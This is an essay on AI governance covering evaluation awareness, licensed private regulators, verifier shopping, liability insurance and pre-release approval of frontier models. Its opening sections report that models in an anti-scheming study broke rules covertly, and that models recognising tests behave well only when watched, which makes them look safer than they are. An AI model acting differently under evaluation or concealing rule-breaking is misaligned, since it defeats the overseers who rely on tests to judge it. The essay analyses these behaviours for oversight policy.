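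In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models in situations that tempt a model to break rules and conceal it. Training cut the rate of such behaviour in one model, o3, from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned about being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer and that its absence made it more common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models getting better at noticing tests.

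A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of ordinary sessions, recognises three-quarters of all tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. An evaluator will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests. The evaluator will get the same result from a second model that never recognises a test and misbehaves in only 1 per cent of ordinary sessions. If the first model's successor recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent, and the developer appears to have made great progress even though the model misbehaves as often as before in ordinary sessions.

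Private scenarios do not stop models from recognizing tests. They work against a system that has learned particular tests, but these models respond to general features of tests, which a new secret test also has. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations in its August 2026 report and concedes that awareness of evaluation may be more common in its models than it believes.

The remedy for diesel cars was to measure their emissions on real roads. The equivalent for a language model is a record of what it does in actual use, and Anthropic's report describes automated monitoring of how its staff use its models. A model is unlikely to mistake actual use for a test, but these records show harm only after the model is in use, and the developer holds them. METR's doubts about the quality of Anthropic's monitoring therefore matter more than they would if tests before release were dependable.

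### Licensed private regulators

Most proposals for stronger oversight than exists today accept that governments lack the expertise to test frontier models. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, revised in 2026, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents or a limit on fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and the government would audit them and could revoke their licences.

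The division is meant to let governments make the decisions that industry standards bodies make now, such as what counts as discrimination. A private regulator could also work in many countries, under licence from each, so that a developer would not need a separate examination in every country. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated, though he first made the proposal with Gillian Hadfield while at OpenAI.

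Several American plans use a similar structure with independent verification organisations, or IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* surveys them:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would oblige the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.
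- Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one would help a company in court without protecting it from liability altogether.
- California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield against lawsuits, failed this year.

Oversight is compulsory under Hadfield and Clark's model but voluntary in the version that the non-profit Fathom promotes, where developers that opt in receive some protection from lawsuits. The voluntary version can achieve less because a developer that expects to fail can stay out.

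### The credit-rating objection

The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed verifiers would face the same pressure that credit rating agencies faced before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade securities made from bundled loans, and could switch to a rival if an analyst refused to give the top grade. Many of the securities were far riskier than their grades implied. The agencies had government approval, and the penalties for bad grades came too late and were too small to change their behaviour. Scholl notes that when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid $745,000.

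Letting developers choose their verifier can make an unsafe model much more likely to pass. Suppose there are five verifiers, the most that Connecticut may approve. None is corrupt or lenient, and each would correctly reject a certain unsafe model 80 per cent of the time. A developer assigned one verifier at random would get the model passed 20 per cent of the time. If the verifiers judge independently, a developer that can keep asking until one agrees would succeed about 67 per cent of the time.

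In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) discuss the rating agencies and the 737 MAX as cases where private oversight broke down. They are more hopeful about private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of lawyers in the United Kingdom. To address such failures, they propose that the government judge each private regulator by results and withdraw the licence of any that fails.

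Judging private regulators by their records works well for harms that happen often. If the banks under one regulator approve twice as much fraud as banks under other regulators, the government will know within months. This method works poorly for catastrophes, because until the first one happens, even a regulator that checks nothing has a perfect record.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests paying evaluators from a common pool funded by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic also supports, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This would remove the pressure that comes from being paid directly by the developer. But developers would also have to lose the freedom to choose their evaluator, or they will still favour the one that asks the fewest questions.

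Scholl replies that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to make private verifiers inventive, because a verifier that receives its clients by lottery has no commercial reason to improve. This is a fair criticism of regulatory markets as a source of innovation, but it is less damaging to random assignment as a way to get honest audits, which has experimental support. One of the studies that Stein and colleagues cite on auditors' independence, Duflo and others (2013), was a two-year trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully,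 and the plants cut their pollution.

The Gujarat auditors knew that someone could return with an instrument and check their chimney readings. An overseer could similarly recheck parts of an AI verifier's work, such as whether it ran the tests it reported and whether a second team gets the same scores. There is no comparable way to recheck a verdict that a model will not cause a catastrophe, so the lesson from Gujarat applies better to testing than to judgements of overall risk.

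### Insurance in place of hired auditors

AI Frontiers proposes replacing verifiers that developers select and pay with a requirement that developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and to charge a reckless company more. Electrical safety offers a precedent. The Malackowskis recount that in 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which were burning down buildings. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories.

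Insurance suits losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay, as electrical fires were. Suppose an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $500 million a year. If its policy covers up to $5 billion, the insurer's share of that expected loss is only $5 million, and the premium will reflect that. Spending an extra $50 million on safety could be an excellent investment for the public but would look like a waste to the insurer. A compulsory policy with a higher limit would help, but no insurer can credibly promise to pay $500 billion.

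The insurer would also have no past claims from which to estimate the 1 in 1,000, so it would need evaluators to do so and would have to ask the developer for the same access that METR needs. But an insurer can refuse cover, and if the law made cover compulsory, that refusal would keep a model off the market. Insurance looks like a better incentive than a hired audit for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent that breaks into a customer's systems, but it would be a supplement for catastrophes.

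### Approval before release

Approval by a public authority would be the strictest arrangement. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme modelled mainly on the FAA's certification of new aircraft types, for any model whose planned training uses more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its safety and security measures.
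2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them.
3. After training come the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that specifies how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

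A developer that plans its own experiments knows what they are, so a regulator following this scheme would also need some private ones. It could draw the tasks after training ends, as a vehicle authority can draw the values for a cut-in test, and run them on its own computers so that the developer does not see them. This would address leaks and building to the test, but not models that can detect when they are being tested.

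*Certified Safe* supports the scheme partly with historical examples. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The paper also cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing. This figure excludes the 346 people who died on two foreign airlines' 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified.

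Frontier AI suits an approval system in several ways. Few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator would have few to examine. Developers know far more about their models than the public does, and having to apply for permission forces them to disclose what they know. Refusal is also a powerful threat. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators withheld certificates for its new cars. Some of the companies also favour approval. Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block releases, though Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would make that power very hard to use and would override parts of state law.

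The first objection to approval is that regulators do not yet know what to require. *Certified Safe* itself lists two unsolved problems: writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Aircraft regulators had decades of accidents to learn from before their requirements became detailed. A regulator that licensed frontier models today would have to invent the requirements and would probably choose ones that are easy to measure.

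Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for chatbots whose requirements are easy to measure. Developers build one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of samples from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent from the second. Unlike AILuminate's score, this penalises a chatbot that refuses everything. But the developer prepares the questions, and passing shows little about the dangers that make people want frontier models licensed.

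A second objection is that approval becomes routine. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan disagrees and thinks strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. The Boeing case gives some support to each view, since the process was demanding and compulsory, but people on both sides followed it without asking the key question.

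Deciding which models need approval is also difficult. *Certified Safe* relies on the amount of computation used in training but concedes that this may be a poor filter. It says algorithms were improving nearly as fast as computation was growing, which was more than fourfold a year. If the computation needed for the same result falls by three-quarters each year, a model at the threshold today could be matched in two years by one that uses a sixteenth as much and needs no approval. Lowering the threshold every year would make more and more small developers seek approval for harmless models.

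Finally, approval before sale does not cover what a company does with a model before selling it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report largely concerned models used inside the company, where they may do research or write code for months before any customer sees them. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use first among its challenges and proposes requiring permission before training begins. That would close the gap, but the regulator would then be licensing research as well as products, and would have to judge each model from its developer's forecast of its abilities.
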